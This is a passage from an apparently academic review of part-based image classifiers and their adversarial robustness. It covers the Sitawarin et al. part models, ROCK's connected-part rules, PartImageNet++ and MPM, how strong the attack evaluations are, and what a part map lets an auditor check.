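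Part labels raised clean accuracy by more than eight points but did not improve adversarial accuracy, which was marginally higher without them. The small gain under attack came from the architecture. The TRADES results make it reasonable to expect that a model could exchange the extra clean accuracy for robustness, but Sitawarin and colleagues did not repeat this comparison with TRADES.

Doubling the number of training pictures to 40,000, without adding part labels, raised the ResNet's adversarial accuracy from 37.7% to 41.9% and its clean accuracy to 77.7%. A part model trained on the larger set reached 44.5% adversarial accuracy and 87.1% clean accuracy. It needed only 2,000 hand-labelled pictures, because a segmenter trained on those could label the rest.

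Whole-object outlines raised the downsampled model's clean accuracy by 6.6 points, and dividing the object into parts added only another 2.1. That second gain is about as large as the variation between object-outline models with different values of $c_{\text{seg}}$, which ranged from 81.3% to 83.5%. Sitawarin and colleagues conclude that part labels are still important, but their figures suggest that showing the network where the object is matters considerably more than labeling its parts.

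The arrangement of the parts seems to matter even less, at least to the small classifier. Averaging each part's map to a single number removes all information about the part's position. A model that did this scored 83.9% on clean inputs and 39.9% under attack, the same as one with a 4 × 4 grid and the same training settings.

This is probably because each part label belongs to one class. The segmenter has separate labels for the head of a quadruped, a bird, a fish and so on, rather than a general label for "head". Once it has labelled some pixels "bird head", it has already identified the object as a bird, and the classifier has little left to do. The segmenter may itself use the arrangement of parts to choose between a bird's head and a reptile's. But the model doesn't need a structural description, and it never has to tell apart objects that share the same parts, as Biederman's cup and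 bucket do.

The classifier doesn't need the part map. In a "two-headed" version, the segmenter and the classifier share an internal representation, but the classifier never receives the finished map. With the best settings, this version reached 85.7% accuracy on clean images and 39.4% under attack, about the same as the downsampled model. The part labels therefore seem to help by improving what the network learns, and basing the decision on parts seems to add little.

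Giving the classifier the original picture as well as the map made it worse. Sitawarin and colleagues had predicted this, reasoning that an attacker could bypass the segmenter and target the weaker classifier. However, most of the loss was in clean accuracy, which fell as low as 72.7%, while adversarial accuracy stayed between 37.7% and 39.5%. Their explanation would lead us to expect a larger loss in adversarial accuracy than in clean accuracy.

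### More classes and newer networks

The 11 groups are easy to tell apart by their parts, but two breeds of dog have the same parts and differ mainly in colour, fur and proportions. Sitawarin (2024), in *New Perspectives on Adversarially Robust Machine Learning Systems*, repeated the comparison with all 158 classes and a smaller perturbation limit of 4/255. Part labels raised a ResNet-50's accuracy from 70.6% to 71.2% on clean pictures and from 31.1% to 34.4% under PGD. With Swin-T, a small transformer, they raised clean accuracy from 76.6% to 78.6% but lowered accuracy under attack from 40.4% to 38.7%. With one version of ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, both accuracies fell by one or two points. Li and colleagues later extended the test to all thousand ImageNet classes.

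Newer networks also leave less room for improvement on the original 11 groups. With PGD attacks at 8/255, the best part model reached 92.5% accuracy on clean images and 57.5% under attack. The same network without parts reached 85.1% and 54.1%, but a different network without parts reached 89.1% and 54.3%. Switching from ResNet-50 to a modern network improved robustness more than adding parts did.

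Sitawarin also tried to avoid hand labelling by using Segment Anything, Meta's general-purpose segmentation model, together with a system that finds objects from a text description. Most of the resulting part maps marked only the body and missed parts such as the head and feet. The maps were still correct for 87% of pixels on average, because background and body make up most of a picture. Sitawarin trained the models on automatically generated outlines of whole objects instead. Compared with hand-drawn part labels, this lowered clean accuracy by 9 points on a ResNet-50 but by only 1.5 points on the best of the newer networks.

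### Noise, backgrounds and textures

Parts might also help with changes not designed to fool the network. To test this, Sitawarin and colleagues compared ten networks of each kind, all trained in the ordinary way. The first test applied 15 kinds of corruption, such as blur, snow and noise. The second put each object on a background from another class. The third replaced the object's texture, as in the experiments of Geirhos and colleagues.

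| Test | ResNet-50 | Bounding-box part model |
|---|---|---|
| Corruptions | 82.3% | 85.8% |
| Wrong background | 58.6% | 65.1% |
| Replaced texture | 40.6% | 45.7% |

The part model did better on all three tests and on each of the 15 corruptions. Its accuracy on clean images was also about one point higher, which may explain part of the difference. The largest gain was on wrong backgrounds, which makes sense for a model that learns to separate objects from backgrounds. Removing the background scores before the second stage made no clear difference, so the classifier had apparently learned to ignore them. The part model still misclassified more than half of the pictures with replaced textures, so learning to outline parts did not stop it from relying on texture.

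### Are the attacks strong enough?

An attack on a segmentation network usually tries to make the network mislabel as many pixels as possible, which is harder than changing one class label. Weak attacks have repeatedly made these networks look safer than they are. *On the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models to Adversarial Attacks* (Arnab, Miksik and Torr, 2017), one of the first large studies, found that transforming the attacked picture, for example by rescaling it, gave considerable protection, but that this became marginal once the attack took the transformation into account.

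*Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation* (Halmosi, Mohos and Jelasity, 2024) tested 22 supposedly robust segmentation models. It ran ten attacks on every picture, with a budget of about 8/255, and kept the most damaging result. Models trained on equal numbers of clean and attacked pictures fell to almost zero on every measure, although earlier papers had reported them as robust. Models trained only on attacked pictures kept some robustness, but less than their pixel accuracy suggested.

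The best of these models still labelled 70.6% of pixels correctly under attack, compared with 93.1% on clean pictures. But 74% of the pixels in that dataset are background. Halmosi and colleagues also measured overlap, which is the area shared by the predicted and true regions divided by the total area they cover. When they averaged overlap over individual pictures and left out the background, it fell from 43.5% to 7.5%. The attacks often erased small objects while large ones survived.

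Matyasko, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *TsallisPGD*, explain that the simplest attack is weak because it increases the average error over all pixels, so much of its effort goes into pixels that are already wrong. Their attack multiplies each pixel's gradient by $p^{1-q}$, where $p$ is the probability the network gives the correct label. It starts with $q = -2$, which concentrates on pixels the network labels correctly and confidently, and gradually raises $q$ to 1, where it becomes the simple attack. On one robust model with a budget of 12/255, the simple attack left 53.1% of pixels correct and the new one left 30.7%. Song, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Erosion Attack for Adversarial Training to Enhance Semantic Segmentation Robustness*, use almost the reverse order, starting with sensitive pixels and spreading the perturbation to more confident ones. They still describe current segmentation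 models as highly vulnerable.

None of these studies attacked the part model itself, but there are good reasons to think its class accuracy is less inflated. Sitawarin and colleagues trained it only on pictures attacked with PGD. Its final output is also a single class label, so an attacker can follow the gradient of that label through both stages without having to decide which pixels to target.

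They also designed attacks on the segmenter. One added the segmentation loss to the attacker's objective, which made the attack weaker. The downsampled model's accuracy rose from 45.4% under ordinary PGD to 57.5% when the segmentation loss had a weight of 0.9. Another attack first pushed the segmenter towards the part map of a different class and then attacked the class label. At its strongest, it reduced the bounding-box model's accuracy to 43.3%, compared with 45.7% under PGD and 39.2% under AutoAttack.

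Other checks found no sign of gradient masking. RayS, a black-box attack, was much weaker than the gradient attacks, leaving the downsampled model with 71.0% accuracy. Raising the perturbation budget to 32/255 reduced the bounding-box model's accuracy to 1.7%. The 39.2% is still an upper bound, and counting an image as misclassified if any of these attacks succeeded would probably lower it a little. But the comparison with ResNet-50 would be wrong only if stronger attacks lowered the part model's accuracy much more than the ResNet's.

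### Reading the part map after an attack

The part map could help an auditor check why the model gave its answer. Sitawarin and colleagues displayed the maps for randomly chosen pictures before and after attack. Successful attacks gave most of the object's pixels the wrong label, but the outlines of the parts and the boundary between object and background stayed largely correct. For an attacked picture of a dog, for example, the map might still show the shapes of a head and a body but label them as a reptile's.

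Sitawarin and colleagues suspect that these stable outlines explain the model's robustness. That may be true for the pictures on which the attack fails. When the attack succeeds, the model is wrong even though the outlines are intact, because its answer depends on the parts' labels.

An auditor could not detect this kind of failure from the map alone, because the map of the attacked dog would show a neat, complete reptile, which agrees with the answer "reptile". An auditor who also had the picture could see the mistake, but could see it just as easily from the answer. The map would be more informative if classes shared part labels, since the auditor could then check claims such as "this is a wheel" separately from the final answer.

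The same problem affects automatic checks. UnMask, a detector that Freitas and colleagues proposed in 2020, extracts an object's parts with a separate network and flags the image if they don't fit the predicted class. Sitawarin and colleagues' model predicts the class from the part map, so the two will usually agree even when both are wrong. A separate segmenter could catch some of these cases, unless the attacker fooled it too. Sitawarin and colleagues note that nobody had tested UnMask against an attacker who knew about it.

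There is also less evidence about the accuracy of the maps than of the class labels. Most of the part models labelled over 80% of pixels correctly on clean pictures and about 70% on attacked ones. When Sitawarin and colleagues aimed PGD directly at the segmenter, it still labelled 62% to 66% correctly. The stronger segmentation attacks might well lower all these figures. Pixel accuracy can also hide the loss of small parts, such as a foot or a side mirror, and an auditor should expect the map to be least reliable for these.

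The map has one advantage over most explanations: the classifier's answer depends only on the segmenter's output. But a coloured map shows only the highest-scoring part at each pixel, while the classifier also receives the lower scores. An attack might therefore change the answer without visibly changing the map, and Sitawarin and colleagues did not look for such attacks. They could test how much the visible map matters by replacing the scores with the map's hard labels and checking whether the answer stays the same.

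In the two-headed version, the map is only a second output, and the classifier could make its prediction without using it. Both versions can produce equally convincing maps and have almost the same accuracy, so an auditor would need to know the model's architecture before treating the map as an explanation.

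## Recognition by written rules about connected parts

The small classifier that Sitawarin and colleagues placed after their segmenter learns how to turn a part map into a class, and it performs about as well without information about where the parts are. In *Recognizing Object by Components with Human Prior Knowledge Enhances Adversarial Robustness*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2022) present ROCK, which replaces that classifier with rules written by people, such as "a bird's torso joins its head". They modelled ROCK on Biederman's theory, although its parts are named pieces such as heads and wings, not geons. ROCK comes closer to a structural description than capsule networks or the two-stage part model do, because it checks how parts connect.

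### From part maps to a score

ROCK's segmenter, a modified ResNet-50, divides the picture into a 28 × 28 grid. It gives each cell a probability for the background and for every part of every category, with separate labels for a bird's head and a cat's head. ROCK then draws a separate map for each category. In the bird map, a cell stays empty if background is at least as probable as all the bird parts combined. Otherwise, the cell gets the label of the most probable bird part.

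Segmenters often leave stray patches of a label around the picture, so ROCK keeps only the largest connected region of each part. Two parts count as linked if their regions touch. Each category has a short list of expected links. For birds in one dataset, the head, wings, tail and feet should each join the body.

The confidence $P_r$ of a link $r$ is the sum, over all the cells in the two regions, of the probability of the winning part. A head and torso that cover 100 cells with an average probability of 0.5 have a confidence of 50. The score for category $c$ is a weighted average over its rules:

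$$S_c = \frac{\sum_r N_r\, m_r\, P_r}{\sum_r N_r}.$$

Here $m_r$ is 1 if the link is present and 0 if it isn't, and $N_r$ is the number of times the link occurred in the training pictures. Suppose birds have two rules, that the head joins the torso (seen 80 times in training) and that the wing joins the torso (seen 20 times). If only the head rule matches, with confidence 50, the score is (80 × 50 + 20 × 0)/100 = 40. If the wing rule also matches, with confidence 30, the score rises to 46. An attacker who then broke only the link between head and torso would reduce it to 6. ROCK chooses the category with the highest score.

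Touching is the only relation in these rules, so a dog with its head attached to the wrong end of its body would still satisfy them. They also can't distinguish Biederman's cup from his bucket, since the handle touches the cylinder in both. ROCK could tell them apart only if the segmenter had already labelled the handle as a cup's or a bucket's.

### Five attacks and AutoAttack

An attacker can't follow the gradient through the link check, because it returns only yes or no. Li and colleagues therefore designed five attacks that avoid it. Four target the segmenter by pushing the cells away from their correct labels, towards the labels of another picture, towards background, or towards random labels, which breaks the parts into fragments. The fifth skips the link check and attacks the rest of the score calculation.

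Pascal-Part-C is a set of 8,609 pictures in ten categories. Without adversarial training, ROCK's clean accuracy on it was 80.7%, compared with 80.0% for an ordinary ResNet-50. The table gives accuracy under attack.

| Model and attack | Budget 1/255 | Budget 2/255 |
|---|---|---|
| ROCK, away from correct labels | 35.5% | 9.4% |
| ROCK, towards another picture's labels | 36.5% | 8.8% |
| ROCK, towards background | 33.1% | 10.6% |
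| ROCK, towards random labels | 29.0% | 8.6% |
| ROCK, score without the link check | 28.2% | 8.7% |
| ROCK, AutoAttack | 23.3% | 5.7% |
| ResNet-50, AutoAttack | 2.9% | 0.0% |

Three of AutoAttack's four attacks need a gradient, so the researchers used the gradient from the strongest of their own five attacks. At a perturbation of 1/255, only an eighth of the usual limit, ROCK did much better than ResNet-50, but at 2/255 it lost nearly all its accuracy. On an easier dataset of only faces and bodies, AutoAttack at 2/255 reduced ROCK's accuracy to 43.3%, which is worse than guessing.

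Adversarial training makes both kinds of network more robust and narrows the difference between them. The next table gives clean accuracy, then accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, both in percent. PartImageNet-C has 125 categories, mostly animals. TRADES-AWP-EMA is a version of TRADES that also perturbs the network's weights during training and averages them over time. ResNeXt-101 is a larger ordinary network.

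| Dataset | Adversarial training | ResNet-50 | ResNeXt-101 | ROCK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pascal-Part-C | PGD | 72.5 / 25.4 | 71.9 / 25.3 | 71.5 / 26.8 |
| Pascal-Part-C | TRADES-AWP-EMA | 70.9 / 26.3 | 75.1 / 28.8 | 73.4 / 31.7 |
| PartImageNet-C | PGD | 49.6 / 10.5 | 53.2 / 10.5 | 51.6 / 11.8 |
| PartImageNet-C | TRADES-AWP-EMA | 52.6 / 11.5 | 55.0 / 14.2 | 54.5 / 17.3 |

With PGD training on Pascal-Part-C, ROCK beats ResNet-50 by 1.4 points. The test set has only about 860 pictures, so this lead is about 12 pictures and could easily be chance. At 4/255, ResNet-50 was half a point ahead. ROCK's 5.8-point lead on PartImageNet-C with TRADES-AWP-EMA is about 120 pictures, so it is much less likely to be chance. Mumuni and Mumuni report that ROCK is significantly more robust than conventional defences, which overstates these results. ROCK also needs adversarial training, which is the main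 conventional defence.

ROCK also did slightly better on corrupted images that weren't designed to fool it. Without adversarial training, it averaged 40.4% accuracy over 15 kinds of corruption, compared with 38.2% for an ordinary classifier with the same modified ResNet-50. When the researchers gave pictures of people the texture of a dog, ROCK classified them as "person" rather than "dog" 45.9% of the time, compared with 22.8% for ResNet-50.

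### How much the rules contribute

Li and colleagues removed ROCK's components one at a time and attacked each version with 40-step PGD on Pascal-Part-C, again without adversarial training. The versions without rules add up the segmenter's probabilities for each category, so they ignore which parts touch.

| Version | Clean accuracy | Under attack at 1/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier, same modified ResNet-50 | 80.0% | 5.4% |
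| Segmenter with whole-object labels | 82.2% | 14.4% |
| Segmenter with part labels | 84.8% | 19.4% |
| Part labels and unweighted rules | 81.1% | 27.5% |
| Full ROCK | 80.7% | 28.2% |

Training the network to segment whole objects added nine points, the largest gain. Dividing the objects into parts added another five, and the rules added eight more. Weighting the rules by how often they occurred in training made little difference. The rules lowered clean accuracy by about four points, perhaps because the segmenter learns only from outlined parts and ROCK applies the rules afterwards.

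The eight-point gain is the most direct evidence that explicit relations between parts help against attacks, but the step that adds these relations also removes the gradient. An attacker can follow the gradient all the way through the versions without rules, but can attack those with rules only indirectly, so some or all of the gain could come from weaker attacks. The researchers did not run AutoAttack on the partial versions. AutoAttack lowered full ROCK's accuracy by 4.9 points more than the best of their own attacks did, but lowered the ordinary classifier's by only 1.5 points more than PGD did. They also did not repeat the comparison with adversarial training, so it is unclear how much the rules contribute to the 17.3% on PartImageNet-C.

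### A query attack that misses most of the errors

*PartImageNet++*, the later paper by Li and colleagues, warns that ROCK's robustness may be overstated. Black-box attacks might help check this because they don't need the model's gradient. One of them, SPSA, estimates a gradient by shifting the pixels by small random amounts and recording how the score changes. With 5,120 queries per picture and a perturbation budget of 8/255, it reduced accuracy on Pascal-Part-C to 52.3% for ROCK and 10.7% for ResNet-50.

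But white-box attacks had already reduced ROCK's accuracy to 5.7% at 2/255. Every perturbation within 2/255 is also within 8/255, so ROCK's true accuracy at the larger budget can't be higher than 5.7%. SPSA therefore failed on at least 46.6% of the pictures even though adversarial examples existed. The same calculation for ResNet-50 gives 10.7%. SPSA overstates ROCK's robustness far more than ResNet-50's, so the 42-point gap between them is not a fair measure of ROCK's advantage.

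The link check probably explains much of this. SPSA's trial shifts were about a quarter of 1/255, which would seldom be enough to create or break a link, so the estimated gradient would contain little information about the links. RayS, a search that uses only the predicted label, was a stronger attack, leaving ROCK with 22.5% accuracy at 4/255, compared with 60.5% under SPSA. It was still much weaker than the white-box attacks.

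The white-box attacks were stronger, which is somewhat reassuring because the opposite would have been a clear sign of gradient masking. However, ROCK's measured robustness depends heavily on the choice of attack. After PGD training on Pascal-Part-C, ROCK kept at least 40.1% accuracy at 8/255 under each of the four attacks on the segmenter, but only 29.0% under the attack that skips the link check. Attacks that skipped the routing likewise exposed the weakness of capsule networks.

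A stronger attack might replace the link check with a smooth measure of how close two parts are to touching, and target the cells between them. A bird's neck may be only a few cells wide on a 28 × 28 grid, so relabelling those cells as background could break the most important link. Another category could then win with a fairly low score. Li and colleagues did not try this attack, so ROCK's lead over ordinary networks should be considered provisional until someone does.

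### Rules in other defences

Other researchers have studied rules that are easier to attack properly. Melacci, Ciravegna and colleagues (2022), in *Domain Knowledge Alleviates Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Label Classifiers*, used rules about labels, such as "every cat is an animal", and converted each into a smooth penalty. For this rule the penalty is

$$\text{cat}(x)\,\big(1-\text{animal}(x)\big).$$

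If a network gives "cat" 0.9 and "animal" 0.2, the penalty is 0.72. The system rejects a picture when its total penalty is too high. This check caught many attacks by people who didn't know the rules. Attackers who knew the rules could avoid rejection by including the penalty in their objective, but they needed a larger perturbation.

*Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Neural Probabilistic Circuits* (Chen and Zhao, 2025) analyses a network that recognizes attributes, such as colour and shape, and passes them to a separate reasoning stage. The paper proves that an attack can change the class probabilities by no more than it changes the attribute probabilities. The reasoning stage therefore doesn't increase the attack's effect, but this result gives no reason to think it reduces it.

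They then made the reasoning stage more tolerant of mistakes. If every pair of classes differs in at least $d$ attributes, the new version can assign a combination with up to $\lfloor (d-1)/2 \rfloor$ wrong attributes to the nearest class. With $d = 3$, for example, a no-entry sign that looks blue instead of red can still count as a no-entry sign. ROCK's rules have no such redundancy between similar categories. On PartImageNet-C, all quadrupeds have the same rules, so the rules can't correct a segmenter that confuses one breed of dog with another.

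Rules also can't reject a wrong answer that obeys them. *Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?* (Corallo, Conti and colleagues, 2026) tested this with backdoors, in which an attacker alters some of the training data so that a hidden trigger later produces a wrong answer. Fixed logical rules blocked the attacker's chosen answer only when it violated them, and the recognition network remained compromised. Similarly, an attacker can fool ROCK without breaking its rules if they can make the segmenter wrongly detect a cat's head touching a cat's torso.

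*UnMask* (Freitas, Chen and colleagues, 2020) argued that changing all of an object's parts is much harder than changing one class label. Its part-based detector ignores how the parts connect, yet it correctly classified up to 93% of images attacked with PGD when the attackers didn't know about it. However, the part maps from Sitawarin and colleagues' model show that one perturbation can relabel most of an object consistently.

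Attacks may disrupt the recognition of relations even more easily than the recognition of objects. In *Adversarial Vulnerability of Relational Reasoning in LVLMs*, Banerjee and Saifuddin (2026) attacked models that answer questions about pictures. Accuracy often fell further on questions such as "Is the biscuit to the left of a banana?" than on questions about which objects were present, though this varied between models and datasets. These models learn relations from data, whereas ROCK calculates them from a map, so this is only indirect evidence about ROCK.

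### What an auditor can check

ROCK's final step is unusually easy to inspect. An auditor can list the links that matched, see how much each added to the score, and recalculate the answer by hand. They can also delete a link from the map to see exactly how much the score depended on it. And they can object to a rule before anyone uses the model, which is impossible with a learned classifier.

The part map still comes from a neural network, and ROCK's way of drawing it can hide conflicting evidence. Suppose a cell has a total probability of 0.45 for cat parts, 0.30 for bird parts and 0.25 for background. ROCK marks this cell as part of a bird on the bird map, because it compares the bird parts only with background. The lower probability reduces the bird's score, but the map may still look like a complete bird. An auditor should compare the winning map with the maps for the next most likely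 categories.

The labels also limit what an auditor can verify. For cars in Pascal-Part-C, Li and colleagues merged wheels and doors into the sides and treated windows and mirrors as background. So an auditor can check that the front of a car joins its side, but not whether ROCK found any wheels.

### Who writes the rules, and for which objects

Li and colleagues chose ROCK's rules themselves and tried to keep them uncontroversial. This was manageable for ten categories, or for 125 categories that share rules within eight groups. Choosing parts for all thousand ImageNet categories took more work. For *PartImageNet++*, Li and colleagues looked up each object's parts in Wikidata, a public database, and asked volunteers when the parts weren't clear from it. For example, the volunteers thought a ram's horns should be a separate part, in addition to the usual four quadruped parts.

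Rules can also come from data. In one experiment, an algorithm divided objects from 45 categories into unnamed regions, and ROCK was given a rule for each pair of regions that touched in 90% of a category's pictures. This version kept 19.6% accuracy at 1/255, compared with 22.6% for ROCK with hand-labelled parts and 6.5% for ResNet-50. Its clean accuracy was eight points lower than with hand-labelled parts. Most of the measured robustness therefore doesn't require hand-written rules or named parts, but legibility does, since an auditor can learn very little from a rule like "region 3 touches region 5".

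Some objects don't suit rules about connected parts. ROCK can't handle a basketball, which has no obvious parts, though its designers suggest treating the curved lines on the ball as parts. *PartImageNet++* marks a flatworm as a single part, so there is no link to check. A picture may also leave out some of an object's parts. A close-up of a dog's face doesn't show the link between head and torso, so the formula scores that rule zero however clear the face is. In *PartImageNet++*, 46% of the annotated pictures have only one or two outlined parts, so ROCK could check at most one link in each.

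## Part labels for all of ImageNet

The part models described so far had fairly easy tests. Sitawarin and colleagues' main experiments used 11 broad groups, and ROCK handled at most 125 categories. Researchers usually compare robust classifiers on all thousand ImageNet categories, which include over a hundred dog breeds. In *PartImageNet++*, Li and colleagues produced part labels for all thousand categories so that they could compare a part-trained network with ordinary robust ones on the standard test. They first published the recognition results in 2024, and the 2026 paper adds experiments on segmentation and learning from few examples.

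### Choosing and outlining the parts

An object's parts aren't always obvious. The older PartImageNet divides a car into a side mirror, a body and a tire. Li and colleagues wanted windows, wheels, a front, a back, a top and two sides, although some of these are surfaces rather than parts in Biederman's sense. They relied on Wikidata and volunteers to choose the parts. Wikidata, for example, divides a hammer into a handle, a striker and a hammerhead.

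They aimed for three to eight parts per category, which together had to cover the whole object. A maraca has only a head and a stick, so to reach three parts they split the stick into a joint and a handle. On an acoustic guitar, the strings lie over the fingerboard, and annotators outlined only the fingerboard. A flatworm's single part is the whole animal, so its part label adds only an outline.

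Fifty annotators spent about 8,000 hours on the work, roughly five minutes for each newly labelled picture. One person outlined the parts in all 100 pictures in a category to keep the boundaries consistent. Inspectors then checked ten of the pictures, and if two were faulty, the whole category had to be done again. The new categories and 90 kept from PartImageNet contain 100,000 pictures with 406,364 outlined parts.

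### Labels for the other pictures

ImageNet has about 1.3 million training pictures, and only about one in thirteen is hand-labelled with parts. Li and colleagues gave the rest pseudo-labels, which are labels predicted by another network. For this they trained Mask R-CNN, a standard network for finding and outlining objects, to find parts. Every training picture already has a category label, so they could rule out parts that its category doesn't have. In a picture of a cat, the network can predict "cat's head" but not "bird's head" or "radio button".

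This filter raised the network's average precision from 37.2 to 40.7 out of 100. The score measures how well the network finds parts and how closely it outlines them. The labels are far from perfect, but general-purpose tools seemed to do worse. In a visual comparison, Segment Anything had trouble with a camel, whose parts have no sharp edges between them. It also doesn't name the regions it finds.

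The pseudo-labels were essential. With hand-drawn labels alone, the final network had 33.0% accuracy under attack, five points lower than the same network with no part labels at all. Li and colleagues suspect that it overfitted the annotated pictures. Scarce labels did not cause this problem on the smaller dataset. Sitawarin and colleagues' model still slightly outperformed the ordinary ResNet-50 under attack (38.9% against 37.7%) when they used part outlines for only 2,000 of their 20,000 training pictures and no pseudo-labels.

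### Part detectors that exist only during training

The new network, the Multi-scale Part-supervised Model (MPM), is a ResNet-50 with small side layers attached. A ResNet-50 turns a picture into successively coarser grids of features, and the last three grids have 28 × 28, 14 × 14 and 7 × 7 cells. A side layer at each of these three grids predicts which part each cell contains. The finer grids locate things more precisely, but their features carry less information about what those things are, so extra connections bring information back to them from the coarser grids.

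The training loss is

$$L = L_{\text{cls}} + \lambda\,\frac{L_{7}+L_{14}+L_{28}}{3}.$$

The first term penalizes a wrong category. The other three penalize wrong part labels on the three grids, and $\lambda$ sets their weight, which is 1 in Li and colleagues' experiments. Adversarial training works as in Sitawarin and colleagues' model, here with a two-step PGD attack at 4/255 that targets only the classification loss.

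The side layers are too simple to identify parts unless the ResNet's own features already distinguish them, so training pushes those features to do so. After training, Li and colleagues delete the side layers, which have about 4.5 million parameters, leaving an ordinary ResNet-50 with 25.6 million. Its robustness figures are easier to trust than ROCK's because an attacker can follow gradients through it as easily as through any other ResNet-50.

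### A gain of about one point

Li and colleagues compared MPM with a ResNet-50 trained in the same way but without part labels. They trained both networks only against $L_\infty$ attacks at 4/255, then ran AutoAttack on 10,000 pictures under four limits. The $L_1$ limit applies to the sum of all the changes to a picture.

| Test | Without part labels | With part labels |
|---|---|---|
| Clean pictures | 67.1% | 67.8% |
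| $L_\infty$, 4/255 | 38.1% | 39.1% |
| $L_\infty$, 8/255 | 12.6% | 13.6% |
| $L_1$, 75 | 5.0% | 6.2% |
| $L_2$, 2 | 21.6% | 24.3% |
| Average of the four attacks | 19.3% | 20.8% |

Part labels helped slightly on every line. The one-point gain at 4/255 amounts to about 100 pictures. Li and colleagues put the sampling error of the four-attack average at under half a point, but they don't report repeated training runs, whose results can also vary slightly.

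The improved training recipe increased robustness more than the part labels did. The best ResNet-50 that other groups had trained adversarially on ImageNet and released averaged 17.1% over the four attacks. The new recipe alone improved on that by 2.2 points, and adding part labels gave another 1.5.

The gain also depends on the design. Accuracy at 4/255 was 36.9% with a side layer on the coarsest grid only, 37.1% with side layers on two grids, and 36.9% with side layers on all three but no connections between the grids. These versions were all slightly less robust to this attack than the network with no part labels.

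Whole-object outlines take less work to draw than part labels, and on the 11 groups they had provided most of the benefit. Here their benefit depends on the attack. Against $L_2$ attacks, object outlines gave 23.6%, most of the gain from 21.6% without outlines to 24.3% with part labels. But against $L_\infty$ attacks at 4/255, they gave 37.3%, again below the network without any outlines, so only the division into parts helped.

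Li and colleagues also rebuilt Sitawarin and colleagues' two-stage design for ImageNet. Its segmenter needs an output for each of 3,308 kinds of part, so the model has 60.9 million parameters. It reached 67.3% on clean images and 38.7% at 4/255, almost the same as MPM. Classifying from a part map therefore had no clear advantage over using part labels in training and then discarding the part detectors.

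The gains were similar on pictures that were corrupted but not attacked. Across 15 kinds of corruption, part labels raised average accuracy from 40.8% to 42.1% with ordinary training, and from 34.9% to 36.4% with adversarial training. But part labels recovered little of the accuracy that adversarial training can take away. When Li and colleagues trained the network adversarially, its accuracy on foggy pictures fell from 53.8% to 10.8%, and part labels raised it to only 11.9%.

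### Why the gain is smaller than on 11 groups

Li and colleagues used plain PGD training, so their results are best compared with the PGD results on the 11 groups, not with the TRADES results, where the gains under attack were larger. With PGD training, the part models on the 11 groups gained 1.5 to 1.7 points under attack, not much more than MPM's one point. The gains differed far more on clean pictures, at about 11 points for the part models on the 11 groups and 0.7 for MPM.

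The number of categories probably explains much of this. In Sitawarin's comparison with all 158 classes of Part-ImageNet, part labels raised a ResNet-50's clean accuracy by only 0.6 points, so most of the clean gain had disappeared without a larger dataset. However, that comparison also used half the perturbation budget, and training against a weaker attack generally reduces clean accuracy less, which leaves less for part labels to recover. Nobody has varied the number of categories and the budget separately. Increasing the number of categories beyond 158 seems to matter little. On 200 ImageNet categories, Li and colleagues found that part labels raised the clean accuracy of a slightly different network, ResNeXt-50, by 1.1 points and its accuracy at 4/255 by 0.9.

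Having more categories could matter because parts no longer distinguish some of them, such as breeds of dog. PartImageNet++ labels the heads of different breeds separately, but to predict those labels correctly, the network needs the same details it already needed to identify the breed. This explanation is plausible but untested. Li and colleagues could test it by comparing the gain for dog breeds with the gain for tools, or by scoring both of their networks on the 11 broad groups. They scored MPM on those groups, but not their own baseline. MPM reached 91.4% on clean pictures and 43.7% at 8/255, ahead of Sitawarin and colleagues' model, though they warn that the two models had different training data.

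Part labels may also help less when the baseline is stronger. ImageNet has about 65 times as many training pictures as the 11-group experiments used, and an ordinary network might learn from them much of what it would learn from part labels. The evidence is mixed. When Sitawarin and colleagues doubled their training set, the part model's lead on clean pictures shrank only from about 10 points to 9, and its lead under attack grew slightly. When they replaced ResNet-50 with EfficientNet-B4, which was already much better on clean pictures, the part model's lead on clean pictures fell to 5.3 points, but its lead under attack was 4.3. Nobody has tested a range of training-set sizes near ImageNet's.

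Errors in the pseudo-labels are probably a smaller factor. Removing the category filter made the labels noticeably worse but lowered MPM's accuracy at 4/255 by only 0.3 points and didn't change its clean accuracy. On the 11 groups, Sitawarin and colleagues replaced nine-tenths of the hand-drawn labels with predicted ones, and clean accuracy fell by less than a point. Near-perfect labels might still help more than these experiments suggest, but drawing them by hand would take about 100,000 hours at the same rate.

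### Agreement with human errors

If part labels make a network see more as people do, it should make mistakes on the same pictures as people. Li and colleagues tested this with distorted photographs that people had classified in an earlier study by Geirhos and colleagues. Their main measure, error consistency, is

$$\kappa = \frac{p_{\text{obs}} - p_{\text{exp}}}{1 - p_{\text{exp}}}.$$

Here $p_{\text{obs}}$ is the share of pictures that the person and the network both get right or both get wrong, and $p_{\text{exp}}$ is the share expected by chance given their accuracies. Suppose each is right 80% of the time. If their errors were unrelated, they would both be right or both be wrong on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of pictures. If the actual share is 76%, the score is 0.08/0.32 = 0.25.

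| Training | Without part labels | With part labels |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.195 | 0.204 |
| Adversarial | 0.252 | 0.261 |

Most of the improvement came from adversarial training, which uses no information about parts. It raised the score by 0.057, while part labels raised it by 0.009. Li and colleagues nonetheless take the results as support for the idea that part-based reasoning reflects human vision.

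The smaller difference may not be real. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meven and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed the same human data for 52 networks by repeatedly resampling the pictures and recalculating the scores. People clearly agreed with each other more than with any network, but each network's confidence interval overlapped with those of its neighbours in the ranking. Li and colleagues give no confidence intervals. Part labels did raise the score by the same amount under both kinds of training, which is slight evidence that the effect is real, but both comparisons rely on the same human answers.

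The effect of adversarial training has more support. In the ranking by Klein and colleagues, ResNet-50s trained against $L_2$ attacks with budgets of 5, 3 and 1 came fifth, sixth and tenth, while the standard ResNet-50 came nineteenth. Some of this gap may reflect differences in accuracy rather than in the kind of mistakes the networks make. Error consistency can't be high when two classifiers differ greatly in accuracy, and adversarial training also brought Li and colleagues' networks closer to human accuracy.

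### What is left for an auditor to read

Like any other ResNet-50, the finished MPM takes in a picture and returns only a category, so it gives an auditor no description of parts. Someone who had kept the side layers could reattach them and display a part map, but the map would only show that the features contain information about parts. The classifier might not use that information, as in Sitawarin and colleagues' two-headed model. A researcher could test this by altering the features that the side layers label "wheel" and checking whether the network still classified the picture as "car". Li and colleagues didn't try this, and they designed the side layers to improve classification rather than to draw accurate maps.

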